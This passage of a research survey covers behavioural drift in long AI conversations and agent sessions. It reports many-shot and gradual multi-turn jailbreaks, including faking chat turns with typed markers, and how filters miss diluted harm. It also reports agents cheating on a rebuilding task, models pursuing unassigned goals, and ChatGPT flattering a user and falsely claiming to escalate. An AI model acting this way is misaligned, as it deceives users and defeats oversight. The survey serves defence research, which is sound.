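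Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. With frequent compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted, so we can conclude little from its results. None of the four alternatives the team tried, including masking and saving the full history to a file, clearly beat an ordinary summary.

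The rules fared worse. The program-rebuilding task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the models had been explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51. A judge model counted the missing rules. One of the researchers independently labeled 110 summaries and mostly agreed with the judge. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually failed to notice that a rule was missing.

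These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because a task score and a count of surviving rules measure different things. A coding agent saves its work in files, so if a summary omits a detail of the program, the agent can find it there. The ban on using the internet isn't in any file, so the agent can't recover it once a summary omits it. Losing the rule also doesn't lower the score, which depends on whether the finished program passes its tests, so an agent that copied the original could score very well.

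Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. They identified 269 conditions that users had set before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept each one. About 6% of the requirements for what to build were missing, but so were 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of the conditions.

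That is far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' test, but the conditions were very different. Wang and colleagues made most of their long histories by joining separate conversations, about 128 for a typical chat history, and usually stated the rule once, at the start. A summarizer could reasonably treat a remark from the first of 128 conversations as no longer relevant. The real sessions were more coherent, and the count included only conditions that still applied to the current task. The 17% is therefore better read as a result from a difficult test than as a forecast for a typical user.

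Repeated compactions can remove many rules even when each one keeps most of them. If each compaction kept a surviving rule with probability *p*, a share *p*ⁿ would remain after *n* compactions. At 81%, about half would remain after three. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured a similar decline for 20 project constraints in a summary of an 88-turn conversation, with 91% surviving one compaction, 62% surviving two and 46% surviving three. The formula underestimates survival in the program-rebuilding task, where about a third of the rules were still present at the tenth compaction. Some models kept most of the rules throughout.

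A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. Some agents in the program-rebuilding task cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they began. The evidence that lost rules change behavior comes from Chen's experiments and the inbox test, which compared the same request with and without the rule.

### A sound model with a drifted history

Restarting with a different model seems a natural way to deal with drift, but the new model may copy the old one's behavior if it receives the old history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit. Messages from other parties urged it to care more about the environment, and each stock served only one of the two aims. The researchers scored drift at each step from the amounts invested:

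$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

The *B* terms are the amounts of money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, in stocks that serve the other aim, and in total. When the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of money in the stocks that serve the other aim. If that share is 30%, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3.

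Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift. The newer models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. The researchers then gave these models the full history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for 10 steps. Qwen and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

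GPT-5 mini struggled to recover when the system prompt lacked a sentence requiring it to use the whole budget, including the money already invested in stocks. This suggests that some of the apparent drift came from an unclear instruction.

Changing the system prompt did not always change a model's behavior either. In another test, the researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen and the standard Claude kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude with extended reasoning. An operator who corrects the system prompt but keeps the old history may see no change in behavior.

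The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the models were assigned to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen still showed much drift after taking over a drifted history. The researchers suggest the effect was weaker because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but other explanations are possible, including the models' own preferences about how to treat patients.

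These takeover results are based on a single drifted run in the fund simulation, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Menon and colleagues handed over the full history, so the results also don't show how much drift a summary would pass on. They still give operators a reason to be careful about keeping the most recent turns word for word, because those turns may contain the worst of the drift.

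The new models inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its context. In a version of the test where the assigned goal changed partway through, several of them put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones GPT-4o mini had bought. A restart would have removed the old conversation but left those stocks in the portfolio.

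## Can training make a model hold steady in long conversations?

Training can make a model better at resisting bad examples in its context. One recent method cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks from about 75% to about 15%. Most of the tests use deliberate attacks, however, so they are weaker evidence that training prevents drift in ordinary conversations.

This defense is in the weights, so it takes up no space in the context, compaction can't delete it, and it is present at the start of every conversation. However, later training can erode it.

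### Why examples can override training

Safety training gives a model a strong initial tendency to behave well, but in-context learning can work against it. Each bad example in the context is evidence that the text follows a different pattern, and with enough examples this evidence can outweigh the training.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe this process with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In a simplified version, the model is continuing either a "safe" or an "unsafe" kind of text, and every example is equally informative. After *n* unsafe examples, the odds are:

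$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid n)}{P(\text{safe} \mid n)} = \frac{\rho_{\text{unsafe}}}{\rho_{\text{safe}}} \times r^n$$

The ρ terms are the probabilities before any examples, and *r* is how many times more likely each example is in unsafe text than in safe text. Suppose the odds start at one to a million and *r* is 2. Twenty examples make the two possibilities about equally likely. If safety training lowers the starting odds to one to a billion, an attacker needs only ten more examples.

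Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it out. In small models trained on artificial data, enough fine-tuning did suppress an unwanted pattern, though larger models needed more. Other formulas fitted the results about as well as their Bayesian one, so the researchers don't claim that language models really are Bayesian.

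The shift is also visible in a model's activations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put increasing numbers of harmful examples before a fixed harmful question. In two small open models, each increase moved the question's activations further from those typical of harmful requests. By 16 examples, they resembled the activations for harmless ones. The researchers interpret this as a temporary version of fine-tuning on the same examples, but their mathematical argument is an approximation that assumes each example has a small effect.

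### The power law of many-shot prompts

A many-shot prompt contains many example exchanges that lead the model to imitate them. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new request. Claude 2.0 resisted after 5 exchanges but complied consistently after 256. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, but some later ones show a weaker form of the problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256.

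Anil and colleagues measured resistance as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply. A high value means that the reply is unlikely. Resistance fell along a power law as the number of examples *n* grew:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

*C* sets the starting level, α sets the rate of decline, and *K* is a floor that resistance approaches but never goes below.

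Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is ½ and *K* is 0, so resistance is *C*/√*n*, and that the model gives in when resistance falls to 1. If *C* is 8, this takes 64 examples. Training that doubles *C* to 16 quadruples the number to 256, but resistance keeps falling as examples are added. Lowering α to ¼ while leaving *C* at 8 would raise the number to 4,096. If the floor, *K*, were above 1, the model would never give in.

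Ordinary safety training raised the starting level but didn't slow the rate of decline. Training models specifically to respond well to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples didn't change the rate or the floor either. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed" the failure. The company had more success with methods that classify and modify prompts before they reach the model.

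### Slowing the decline

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery, who had also worked on the 2024 study, did change the rate in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which the assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, then behaved properly in its final reply. The model learned only from that final reply. The rest were ordinary conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve in-context learning.

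They also tested an input clean-up. Chat software uses special markers to show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. An attacker can type these markers into a message to make invented exchanges look real. The clean-up removes the typed markers, so the attacker has to use made-up labels instead. Half of the many-shot training examples used such labels, so the model also learned to resist prompts that had been through the clean-up.

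The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 bad examples (28 for the third set of harmful questions). The fine-tuning used separate examples from the first set of harmful questions and from the insults, but nothing from the other two sets.

| Test | No defense | Clean-up only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
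| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar ratings except for insults with clean-up only, where it accepted 46%.

Fine-tuning removed the decline in resistance on three of the four tests. On the first set of harmful questions, it only slowed the decline. The slope there, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.022 with clean-up alone, −0.011 with fine-tuning alone and −0.013 with both. On the insult test, clean-up alone raised resistance but left the slope unchanged at −0.013. At the maximum length, using both defenses gave the highest resistance on three tests and tied with fine-tuning alone on the first set of harmful questions.

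Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on that first set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length they could test, but many current models accept much longer prompts.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the made-up labels in their training data. A model fine-tuned without those labels didn't resist attacks that differed from the ones in its training data. Length may also have mattered. The 2024 team trained on up to 10 examples and, in the supervised version, tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the behavior, and tested on no more than 48. Their results therefore show only that training can hold resistance steady at lengths it has covered.

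The clean-up may also work less well on stronger models. The researchers suspect that their small model sometimes failed to recognize the made-up labels as a conversation. In the 2024 study, changing the format of the exchanges affected how much resistance there was at the start but not how fast it declined, and seemed to make the attack more effective.

### Agents that copy themselves

An agent's own earlier actions can also serve as examples, even when nobody is attacking it. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that kept repeating their earlier actions instead of responding to new information. They found that each token of a new reply gave unusually high attention to the tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to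 the user's messages stayed about the same.

Their remedy relies on the fact that an agent with a shorter history has less to copy. At each step, the software generates one action from the full history and another from only the recent rounds. It carries out the full-history action, so the agent keeps getting into the situations where copying causes trouble. Training then teaches the model to prefer the short-history action, using a method called direct preference optimization:

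$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{\text{short}} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{\text{short}} \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{\text{long}} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{\text{long}} \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and *c* is the short history. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to it. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to choose the short-history action and less likely to choose the other. No one has to label which action was better.

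The team tested the method in eight environments, including mazes, online shopping and the number game 2048. The table gives the agent's average scores out of 100 with different amounts of history. "Periodic clearing" lets the history grow to 12 rounds, then cuts it back to the most recent round.

| History available | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
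|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Summary and latest round | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Training raised Qwen's task success by 2 to 5 points but did almost nothing for Llama's. Clearing the history helped both far more, raising the untrained Qwen by 14.5 points and the untrained Llama by 10.9 compared with keeping everything. In Qwen, training reduced the attention linked to copying by 11 to 14.5%, and scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Wan and colleagues didn't test whether the trained agents also kept to their operator's rules for longer.

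### Training on attacks that build up gradually

Many attackers start with harmless questions and move toward a harmful request over several turns, rather than supplying a long list of examples. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that three open models usually answered safely on the first turn, but their rate of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations.

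*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on such conversations. The data included 4,000 attacks generated by five methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Before each reply, the trained model writes a short assessment that lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority, and scores both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation. The model then rates the overall risk and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse.

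Training lowered the average success rate across seven attack methods from 74.9% to 14.5%. The training data did not include two of these methods, and their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training lowered the average for Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

The assessments probably account for part of the gain. Two other models, which were also trained on multi-turn attacks but wrote no assessments, still failed 44.4% and 37.5% of the time. Their training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assessments. The assessments averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks.

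In their many-shot study, Chen and colleagues also compared two earlier methods of multi-turn safety training, MTSA and MUSE. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 33.3% with MTSA and 30.3% with MUSE. The team's own defense, which needs no training, lowered the rate to 2.8% by adding a single example of a refused request at the end of the prompt. The example's position mattered a lot, as it does for reminders. In one many-shot test, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time with the example at the end and 58.0% with it at the start.

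Training on long dialogues may not be necessary. Another method, also named TRACE, trains only on single requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that multi-turn training covers only the strategies in its dialogues, while many different conversations lead to similar harmful answers. Their method gives extra weight to the parts of a safe answer that lead to a refusal. It also suppresses selected words in harmful answers, along with likely substitutes. In tests on five open models, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 28.98% of the time on average, compared with 52.81% for previous methods.

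Training also appears to help models that handle both images and text. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports fewer successful attacks at every dialogue length tested. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), training on 11,270 dialogues with images reduced attack success by more than 10% and improved helpfulness by at least 13%.

Even if a model doesn't drift, its failure rate per turn has to be low, because each turn of a long conversation brings another chance of failure. The probabilities of staying safe on each turn multiply, as they do for a rule that has to survive several compactions. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculates that a 95% chance of safety on each turn guarantees only a 60% chance over 10 turns, 36% over 20 and 8% over 50.

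### Does resistance make a model less adaptable?

Users often want a model to learn from its context. A customer who asks for short answers shouldn't have to repeat the request, and a programmer may want an agent to copy the style of existing code. A model trained to ignore earlier text would lose this ability.

Anil and colleagues found that learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of power law as learning from harmful ones, and that larger models tended to do both faster. If the same mechanism is responsible for both, training that weakens one could also weaken the other. After their targeted training, harmless examples no longer made good answers more likely. This is ambiguous evidence of such weakening, because the model had already learned to give those answers without examples, so the examples could add little.

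Ackerman and Panickssery ran a more informative test, using a task that the model could solve only by learning from the examples. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of the words "evens" and "odds", and the prompt didn't explain the rule. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original, but its training had included number puzzles with a similar format, so the result may not extend to every kind of in-context learning. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

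The fine-tuned model did somewhat worse than the original in long, harmless conversations. In continuations of real chats, Claude rated the original model's reply better in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. The fine-tuned model's replies contained less explanation and fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this difference.

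The best reply to the objection is that training can target particular patterns. During attacks, Miah and colleagues' model noted signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but it almost never did so in harmless conversations. It fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% under a competing method that also has the model reason before it answers. In Chen and colleagues' test, MUSE raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 9% to 28%. Overcaution therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model and isn't an inevitable result of making it resistant.

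Targeting is harder when the bad pattern looks harmless. A refund isn't dangerous in itself, and whether it's wrong depends on the shop's rules. A model trained to detect manipulation might miss it when a customer politely mentions a late parcel. Wan and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to identify the bad pattern, but it favors whatever the agent would do with less history. It could therefore teach the agent to ignore an important instruction that a customer gave in message 3.

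To fix its refund problem, the shop would probably need training examples in which the agent still applies the 30-day limit after exceptions have accumulated, as well as examples in which it rightly adapts to a customer's request. None of these studies trained a model on both kinds of example.

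## Can a filter on inputs catch drift?

A shop that can't retrain its agent can still filter the agent's inputs. A filter can catch a conversation that is moving toward recognizable harm if it checks the whole conversation and someone acts on the alarm. It will usually miss drift that contains nothing harmful, such as an agent gradually giving more generous refunds.

An input classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores text on its way to the main model, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software can block the message, warn the user or alert staff. Some providers also classify the model's replies, which is where drift shows up. For example, an agent may start offering refunds unprompted even if the customer hasn't typed anything suspicious.

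A separate classifier takes no part in the conversation, so it doesn't pick up the agent's habits. If it reads only message 60, the earlier exceptions can't bias its judgment, but it also can't use them as evidence of drift.

### Twenty messages below the threshold

A filter can judge each message on its own, judge the whole prompt at once, or track the course of the conversation by comparing each new turn with the earlier ones. An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters.

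Suppose the shop's filter raises an alarm at 0.5, and an ordinary message scores 0.01. A customer with a dozen orders sends 20 messages that each score 0.05. The first mentions a late parcel, and in many of the later ones the customer asks, "Could you do the same for this order?" No message comes near the threshold, but by the twentieth the agent has broken the rules by refunding most of the orders.

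A filter that follows the conversation could keep a running total *C*. After each message it adds the score *s*, subtracts the ordinary level, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - 0.01)$$

The total rises by 0.04 per message and reaches 0.8 after twenty. With an alarm at 0.6, the shop would get a warning at message 15. Subtracting the ordinary level keeps the total at zero in a session of 500 ordinary messages, where a plain sum would reach 5.

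This works only because each message scored slightly above normal. "Could you do the same for this order?" might well score 0.01, and then the total would never rise. To catch a message like that, the filter would have to score each message in light of the earlier ones.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. In their notation, *y*(*S*) is 1 if the conversation *S* as a whole violates a policy, *g* is the score of one turn by itself, and *G* is the score of that turn given the turns before it. The failure occurs when

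$$y(S) = 1, \qquad \max_i\, g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i\, G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \geq \theta$$

where τ and θ are the two alarm thresholds. The last condition limits the definition to conversations that some filter with access to the history could detect. It doesn't guarantee that such a filter exists for every kind of drift.

The detector tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has started refusing less often. The refusal signal comes closest to measuring drift because it tracks the model's behavior.

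The team scored detectors by the probability that an unsafe conversation ranks above a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On synthetic conversations with eight user turns, three existing models that read the full transcript scored about 1. On 972 conversations with messages written by people, one of them, Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. The team's own detector, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached 0.919.

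These tests are probably easier than real use. In the human-written set, the unsafe conversations came from people testing a model's safeguards and the safe ones from ordinary users, so a detector could score well partly by telling the two collections apart. Each conversation also had only three user turns, so the tests give little evidence of how a detector would perform at message 100. Mishra and colleagues did avoid a worse problem in an older dataset, where a detector could get a perfect score by counting turns because every unsafe conversation had three user turns and every safe one had one.

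Other work also supports judging the accumulated conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tested image generators with stories that were hateful as a whole, though each request could look harmless on its own. A monitor that read the user's requests in order caught most of these stories with very few false alarms. *THRD* (2026) describes a defense that also judges each of the model's replies and uses the result to decide how to handle the next turn. A reply that is slightly too helpful may not break any rule, but it can show where the conversation is heading.

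### Why long histories are hard to judge

A filter that reads the whole history must also process a long context. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe or unsafe samples in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models, which are classifiers trained to detect unsafe text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe samples the models detected fell from 76% to 25% on average. Their accuracy on safe samples hardly changed.

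Length explains only part of this loss. When the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe sample, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as the unsafe sample became a smaller share of the text. In six models the team examined more closely, attention on that sample fell by a factor of three to five.

Splitting the text into chunks and judging each one separately raised the six models' average by 22% across five benchmarks. Chunking helps when one passage is harmful by itself, but it is less useful for drift, because a filter that reads the refund requests in separate chunks may miss the pattern that connects them.

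Some filters don't process the whole text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a guard whose default text encoder stops after 256 tokens. In a test of whether answers matched their source documents, the source came first, so the encoder cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens.

Even a filter that reads the whole history accurately may find nothing harmful in it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that long contexts weakened the safety behavior of several open models from 2024 even when the examples in them were harmless. The length of the context mattered more than its content. A filter would have found nothing wrong with those examples, though it could have caught the final request, which was still clearly harmful. Ordinary drift may not include such a request.

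### What providers run

In a 2024 study, Anil and colleagues lowered the success rate of a many-shot attack from 61% to 2% by adding warnings before and after the prompt, which is closer to a reminder than to a filter. They tested prompts with 205 examples in one category, deception, and left the effect on ordinary usefulness for later work. The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures* instead credits the drop to a technique that classifies and modifies prompts.

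Putting examples of refused requests before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, which fits the later finding that such examples work better at the end.

Anthropic has since developed classifiers that screen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

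The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give. It is designed to stop people from extracting dangerous information, so it isn't designed to flag a generous refund.

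OpenAI also combines human review with classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs in the same conversation. A separate model writes temporary notes, called "safety summaries", that carry such signs into later conversations.

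In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The work covers only those two kinds of danger. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors, and an error could make ChatGPT too cautious in a later conversation.

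### False alarms and cost

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance in a long session. If a filter wrongly refused 0.05% of exchanges, independently of one another, a session of 300 exchanges would have a 14% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. At 0.38%, the chance would be 68%. In practice the errors would cluster. A nurse asking about overdoses might trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never would.

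Judging a conversation by its course creates a different problem, because legitimate conversations also change course. A programmer may start by asking about a broken web page and end up asking how attackers exploit it. Mishra and colleagues' detector uses distance from the opening topic as one of its signals, and that distance would rise in this session too.

Mistakes at this level can also do the user more harm. A person can rephrase one blocked message, but may lose an afternoon's work if the software ends the session. Mishra and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as a warning, an entry in an audit log or a switch to stricter rules.

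Small tests can't show whether false alarms are rare enough. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) had a language model look for signs of unhealthy attachment in 30 synthetic dialogues, with five evaluations of each and three levels of sensitivity. The model sometimes detected a problem in the user's first message. Even if all 30 had been harmless and none had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still have been almost 10%.

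Rereading the whole history after every turn takes a lot of computation. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a filter that reads only the new turn processes 50,000 tokens over 100 turns, while one that rereads everything processes about 2.5 million, unless it can reuse earlier computation. Checking every tenth turn reduces the total to 275,000, but drift may continue for nine turns before the next check.

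Anthropic's first stage needs little extra computation because its probe reads activations that the model has already computed. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation. The shop couldn't easily build such a probe for a closed model, whose activations it can't access. It could train a separate classifier, but, as the kNNGuard study points out, that would delay every request and require new training data whenever the policy changed.

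### Detecting drift and acting on it

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs over about 300 hours and more than a million words of conversation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

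Adler (2025) ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on transcripts of ChatGPT's conversations with Brooks, and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had developed the classifiers with MIT and released them publicly. According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique.

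The classifiers judged ChatGPT's replies, so the result supports checking outputs more than filtering inputs. The overall percentages also don't show whether the flattery grew as the conversation went on. To use the classifiers as an alarm, OpenAI would need to know how often they flag ordinary friendly chats.

In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler argues that OpenAI could have detected the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." Futurism found no public sign that OpenAI was using the classifiers. The case shows that OpenAI had a suitable detector, but not that anyone there saw an alarm and ignored it.

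Brooks's direct warnings didn't lead to effective action either. He wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. ChatGPT had already told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't do this. The company told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved responses to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

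Adler suggests nudging users to end long chats and start new ones, which addresses drift more directly than blocking a message does. If the shop's filter blocks message 61, the previous 60 messages are still in the context when the agent answers message 62. The shop would also need to start a new conversation without the old history, or have a staff member take over the refunds.

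## Can steadying a model's internal activity stop drift?

Holding a model's activations within a normal range can stop some kinds of drift. In two open models, this cut harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on standard tests. It also prevented dangerous replies in the few long conversations where researchers tried it. But the method only keeps a model acting like an assistant, so it wouldn't stop an agent from giving out too many refunds while still acting like one.

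This method changes the activations while the model computes its reply, so only someone who runs the model can apply it. A filter, by contrast, works on text before or after the model processes it.

### Directions in activation space

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and in Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many traits of a reply correspond roughly to directions in that space.

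To find a direction for politeness, a researcher could record the activations during many polite replies and many rude ones, average each group, and subtract the rude average from the polite one. The result, *v*, is an arrow pointing from rude to polite. For a new activation *h*, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far *h* lies along the arrow. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of *h* and *v*. Steering usually means adding a multiple of *v* to *h* at every token, which should make the replies more polite if the direction is a good one.

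In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied this method to the assistant character that developers train models to play. Earlier work on "persona vectors" had found directions for single traits, such as sycophancy. The team studied three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They published the paper in January 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference.

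With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from lawyer and editor to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gives 1,200 replies per role. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model had really taken on the role, and the team dropped the replies where it hadn't. Averaging the activations over the remaining replies gave a vector for each role. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

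$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

The first term comes from replies the model gave as itself, and *R* is the number of role vectors from replies in which the model fully played its role. The team computed a separate axis for each layer.

A second calculation, which didn't single out the assistant, gave a similar direction. The researchers found the line along which the role vectors differed most. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this line, but somewhere in the middle on the other main lines of variation.

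Pushing activations along the axis changed the models' behavior. When Qwen was instructed to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers some independent support. The paper builds a similar direction and finds that strengthening or weakening certain internal features moves a model between the assistant and role-playing ends. It treats the direction as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. That caution seems right, and Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single straight line captures the whole character.

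### Which conversations move a model along the axis

To study drift in three models, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, and gave the tested models no system prompt. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical ones, they moved well toward the role-playing end. All three showed this pattern, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

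The coding result may be consistent with ContextEcho, where most models drifted after a real coding session, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues read activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues scored answers to personal questions. A model could stay near the assistant end while it writes code and still claim to have favorites when asked. Ding and colleagues define drift by the style of the answers and don't assume that any hidden persona has changed.

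Position on the axis also predicted harmful behavior, though only moderately. In a separate test, the first turn assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second made a harmful request. Across 2,750 such openings, the model's position in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther from that end, the rate depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

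### The latest message matters most

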